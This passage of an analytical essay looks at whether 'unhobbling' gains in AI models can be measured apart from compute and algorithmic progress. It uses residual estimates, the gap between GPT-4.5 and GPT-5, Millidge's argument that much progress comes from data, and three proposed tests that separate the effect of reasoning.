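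Independent researchers have used a similar design to study pre-training. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combines seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. At about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The essay concludes that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

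Its compute figures combine less neatly. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12 times as much compute and better recipes to 3.7 times as much, which would multiply to 44. Changing both gave a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Noise may explain some of the difference, since each combination in the grid was trained only once. But the result suggests that even apparently independent gains can overlap when converted into compute.

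The essay's experiments were also small, and it gives reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. Many changes to model recipes were meant to keep very large training runs stable, so they don't help small runs. Careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text.

No outside group appears to have published the four-model experiment for reasoning training at the frontier. Forethought says nobody has produced a clean function relating training compute to the gain from it. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since the largest training runs use more than ten million times as much compute as the largest runs in the pre-training essay. A leading company has already paid for its large base models and would need to add only the post-training runs. Outsiders usually can't get those models, or the data and settings the company used to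 post-train them.

Forethought describes two further difficulties that more money wouldn't solve. First, reasoning training comes after several stages of training and data selection, so a researcher has to decide which of those to keep the same across model sizes. If the large model was trained on more worked mathematics than the small one, a difference between them might not be due to size. Second, much of the value of reinforcement learning probably comes from helping a model with tasks unlike those it trained on, and Forethought knows of no clear public measure of that benefit. Researchers can run the experiment on open model families whose developers release base models in several sizes, but they would have to extrapolate the result to the leading commercial models, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

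## Unexplained gains labelled as unhobbling

Because few people can run such experiments, it is tempting to estimate unhobbling by subtraction. A forecaster takes the total improvement in AI models, subtracts the parts due to training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and calls whatever is left unhobbling. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), this leftover, the residual, is:

residual = observed progress − growth in training compute − gain in algorithmic efficiency

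In an invented example, models improve by the equivalent of 4 OOMs in three years. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute accounts for 2.1 OOMs, and the 2024 pre-training rate of 2.7-fold a year accounts for another 1.3. The residual is 0.6 OOM, a fourfold gain. But the pre-training rate has a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3, so the residual could be anything from 1.1 OOMs to −0.5. A forecaster who labelled it unhobbling could report anything from a 14-fold gain to a threefold loss without having examined any technique.

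The efficiency rate is also a kind of residual, because Ho and colleagues estimated it from the improvement over time that larger models and more text couldn't explain. Whitfill argues that hidden differences between laboratories could badly bias this estimate. Subtracting the rate from the total therefore gives a second residual that depends on the first.

Economists have had the same problem since the 1950s. In 1957, Robert Solow attributed about one-eighth of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 to more capital per worker. He called the rest "technical change", by which he meant anything that let the same inputs produce more, including a better-educated workforce. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large remainder in American growth since 1870 and called it a "measure of our ignorance". Abramovitz's name is more accurate, because a government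 that wanted faster growth couldn't tell from the remainder whether to fund schools or laboratories. Later economists reduced the remainder by measuring possible causes, such as education, separately.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5's unexplained gain is unusually large. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model so far, and one that answers without reasoning first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified (news article, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*), and GPT-5 solved 74.9% of a 477-problem subset (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5*).

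At a rate of 2.7-fold a year, better pre-training methods would raise effective compute by a factor of about 1.5 in the five months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, but if GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, its effective compute would be about 0.8 times the older model's. Based on the usual inputs, GPT-5 would then be expected to perform slightly worse, so the whole improvement would go into the residual.

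A weak baseline could also produce a residual, but GPT-4.5 seems to have performed about as well as its compute implied, although some people found it disappointing. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated the effect of pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about 10 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or above the resulting trend. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said the model matched what the company expected from its scale.

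Epoch AI uses post-training to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning training then allowed them to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. GPT-5 would therefore beat GPT-4.5 as long as it used more than about a tenth as much compute. This counts as an explanation because it names a technique and uses an estimate of its effect, although the estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark.

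Epoch AI counts only the compute used in the final training run. It thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of the compute missing from GPT-5's final run may have gone into finding a better way to train it.

The residual also depends on the compute figure that a forecaster subtracts. Compute for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, or 56-fold (1.7 OOMs) over two and a half years. But most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, an increase of under 0.5 OOM. For these models, subtracting the trend instead of the compute they used makes the residual at least 1.2 OOMs too small.

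Several causes could explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5*, confirms that the company used reinforcement learning to teach the reasoning version to think before answering. Inference compute also matters. GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). Much less is known about the other possible causes.

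| Possible cause | What is known about GPT-5 | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI used it, in an undisclosed amount | Scores of one base model after different amounts of it |
| Better data | OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data | The old training recipe run on the new data |
| Distillation | Plausible but unconfirmed | A record of which models wrote the training data |
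| More inference compute | The highest setting writes very long chains of thought | Both models tested with equal compute per problem |
| Training aimed at benchmarks | Unknown | New private tests, and tasks that nobody trained for |

Calling the whole gap unhobbling hides these differences. The label might fit reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but better data could teach new abilities, and training aimed at benchmarks could raise scores without making the model much more useful. Because models generalise to some extent, Ho suspects that such benchmark training inflates estimates of software progress only slightly, though he can't say by how much.

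### Millidge's case for data

Forecasters often use another label, "algorithmic progress", for all gains that more compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a large part of these gains comes from better data.

Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He writes that the two have practically identical designs and training setups, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly unfiltered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge thinks matching Qwen3's performance using Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of such data were unlimited.

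He uses "better data" mostly to mean data that resembles the tasks people test. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. They also build copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon where models can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. Llama 2 would probably still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests that. If he is right, some of the residual reflects a closer match between training and tests, and progress on untested tasks has been slower.

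Millidge counts reasoning training as one of the few important algorithmic advances of recent years, but he gives data part of the credit for that too. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, and he thinks better data got base models to that point. If he is right, a forecaster who calls the whole gain unhobbling credits post-training with work developers did earlier.

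He admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his claim is in theory "just vibes". In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the claim the best argument he knows for the importance of data, but he isn't sure the numbers add up. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and generated data still find very fast progress. Ho's 2024 study attributed most software progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

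Another case shows how easily people attribute an unexplained gain to the cause they favour. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study explained 6,930-fold of a 22,000-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained. A writer on the online forum LessWrong linked to the study in support of Millidge's claim. One of the study's co-authors replied that they had never said data must explain the remainder, and the writer conceded the mistake. The study also measured error in predicting text, which may not reflect gains from data chosen to improve benchmark scores.

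Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. The experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data* do nearly this, and their results suggest that data matters more than model design. They also support his view that good data is data that suits the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that included research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which most of the Pile's sources didn't help with. But the experiments used no expert-written or generated data, which matter most to Millidge's argument about recent models.

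In these controlled experiments, better data and better recipes together gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years. The usual rate of threefold a year would give 729-fold, about 50 times as much. The essay suggests several reasons for the gap, including gains that appear only in larger models and test scores that respond differently from text prediction. Unhobbling can't explain the gap, because neither the experiments nor the threefold rate includes any post-training. Someone who had only the two totals could still easily have labelled the gap unhobbling.

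### The dispute over OOMs of unhobbling

Critics have also asked whether unhobbling is a measurable quantity. In 2024, a critic of *Situational Awareness* argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Aschenbrenner's OOMs (orders of magnitude) are a made-up unit. The critic accepted orders of magnitude as such, but complained that Aschenbrenner uses them for computing power, better algorithms and capability, often without making clear which he means. On this view, the combined unit has no meaning outside his story about exponential growth.

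A commenter replied that each part has a definition, and that unhobbling means the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. The commenter conceded that unhobbling is hand-wavy and hard to measure but denied that this makes it unreal.

The critic replied that chain-of-thought and scaffolding do make models better, but doubted that they make them exponentially better or will keep doing so. This reply conflates the size of a gain with whether gains will continue. A single technique can provide a gain of one order of magnitude even if no one expects another the next year, but a yearly rate of unhobbling requires evidence that such gains continue.

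The commenter is right about individual techniques, since the definition is essentially the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The critic has the better case about the total, because nobody has added the separate gains together on one test and some tools have no CEG.

The critic's more serious objection is that any failure can be blamed on hobbling. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4's raw intelligence at roughly the level of a smart high-school student and attributes most of its shortcomings to hobbling. If GPT-4 fails at something a high-school student can do and a later model succeeds, he can say that GPT-4 was hobbled and that developers unhobbled the later model. Both results fit the theory, unless someone says beforehand which technique will fix the failure.

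### Grading the forecast after a year

In mid-2025, another writer on LessWrong checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against a year of public data and found them mostly on track. The compute forecast could be properly tested because it gave a specific number. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were a third to half an order of magnitude below the predicted line, while xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above it. The largest training clusters and AI revenue had also fallen behind the forecasts.

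The unhobbling part was much easier to pass. The grader tested a forecast of 0.5 OOM a year, although Aschenbrenner's table gives no number for unhobbling. The grader collected techniques published in the previous year and estimated that new training methods typically gave gains of 2 to 5 times and inference methods 1 to 3 times. After allowing for failures and overlap, the grader estimated a total of about 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and judged the forecast reasonable.

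Some of these multipliers aren't in units of compute. For example, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The grader recorded this as a 4.5-fold jump, the ratio of the two scores. Calculating a CEG would require estimating how much more pre-training would have been needed to reach 71%, which could be far more or less than 4.5 times as much. Another entry measures a saving in human feedback, which doesn't convert into training compute either.

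The method also makes it easier for the forecast to pass. Researchers publish techniques that work, so a search of a year's papers will almost always find some gains. The range of 0.2 to 0.9 covers yearly factors from 1.6 to 8, and the grader thought that secret techniques at the leading companies almost certainly made the true figure higher. The grader could therefore have attributed a low estimate to secrecy. The grader did look for negative results and openly called the calculation unrigorous, so the main fault is that the forecast gave no number to check.

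Aschenbrenner's qualitative predictions were easier to falsify. He expected models to use more background information, operate computers and think for longer by 2027. If developers had tried these things and they hadn't helped, he would have been wrong.

### Three tests of the label

A forecaster can test whether a gain should be called unhobbling by checking whether anyone identified the gain and estimated its size in advance, whether the technique improves the old model with its weights unchanged, and whether removing the technique from the new model removes the gain.

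#### A prediction made in advance

Longer thinking comes closest to passing the first test. Aschenbrenner named it in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and said that about 1.2 OOMs of inference compute would substitute for 1 OOM of training compute. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models on a mathematics test, chains of thought became about 30 times longer, or 1.5 OOMs. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that would substitute for 1.2 OOMs of training compute, a factor of about 17.

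Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning models was about 10, so the prediction was roughly the right size. However, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100, which would fit almost any reasonable prediction. The estimates also include the effect of the training, not only that of the longer answers.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5. Estimates of the gain from reasoning training came from earlier models, so they weren't made up to fit GPT-5. But Epoch AI published its explanation in September 2025, a month after the release, and didn't predict a score. Chen's claim that GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections would be a good example of this test applied to compute if OpenAI had published the projections beforehand.

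#### The old model with its weights unchanged

The second test is the strictest, because a technique that works without changing a model's weights can't have taught the model anything. Chain-of-thought prompting passes this test, as do the memory settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

RLHF and reasoning training can't pass the test directly because they change the weights. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that post-training and longer context involve training new models rather than unlocking old ones. That goes too far, since training can also make existing abilities easier to use. A fairer version of the test gives the old model the same inference compute as the new one, through longer prompted reasoning or repeated attempts, and measures how much of the gap between them closes.

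GPT-4.5 would be a good model to try this on. If it came close to GPT-5's scores with the same number of operations per problem, most of the residual would come from applying inference compute to abilities GPT-4.5 already had. If it still scored far lower, GPT-5's training must have added something. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

#### The new model without the technique

GPT-5 provides some data for the third test because users can turn down its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes a minimal setting that answers without extensive reasoning first. On an index of eight benchmarks, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 a score of 68 at high effort, 64 at low effort and 44 at minimal effort. The minimal-effort score was close to that of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A modest amount of reasoning therefore restored 20 of the 24 points lost at minimal effort.

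OpenAI's own launch scores allow a comparison with GPT-4o. The last column below gives the share of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o that disappears without thinking:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 without thinking | GPT-5 with thinking | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.8% | 52.8% | 74.9% | 50% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 25.8% | 26.7% | 88.0% | 99% |
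| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 0.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 45% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, running code) | 42.1% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 50% |

Thinking accounts for nearly all of the gain in code editing and about half of the gain on the other tests. GPT-5 scored about 37 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than GPT-4.5, which scored 38%. Without thinking, GPT-5 loses 22 of those points, or 60% of the gain. The two models may have used different scaffolds and sets of problems, however.

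These figures show how much GPT-5 depends on thinking before it answers, but they don't measure the full effect of reasoning training. Turning thinking off doesn't undo the changes that reinforcement learning made to the weights, so some of the remaining gain may also come from that training. The setting can also exaggerate the loss from turning thinking off, because GPT-5 at minimal effort wrote fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and may have skipped the ordinary working that an older model includes in its answers. The scores in the table may also come from more than one set of weights, because GPT-5 in ChatGPT combines reasoning and non-reasoning models.

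To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have to test GPT-5 as it was just before that training, with the same number of tokens per problem. Without that result, GPT-5's remaining 15-point lead over GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified could come from reinforcement learning, better data, distillation or a better scaffold.
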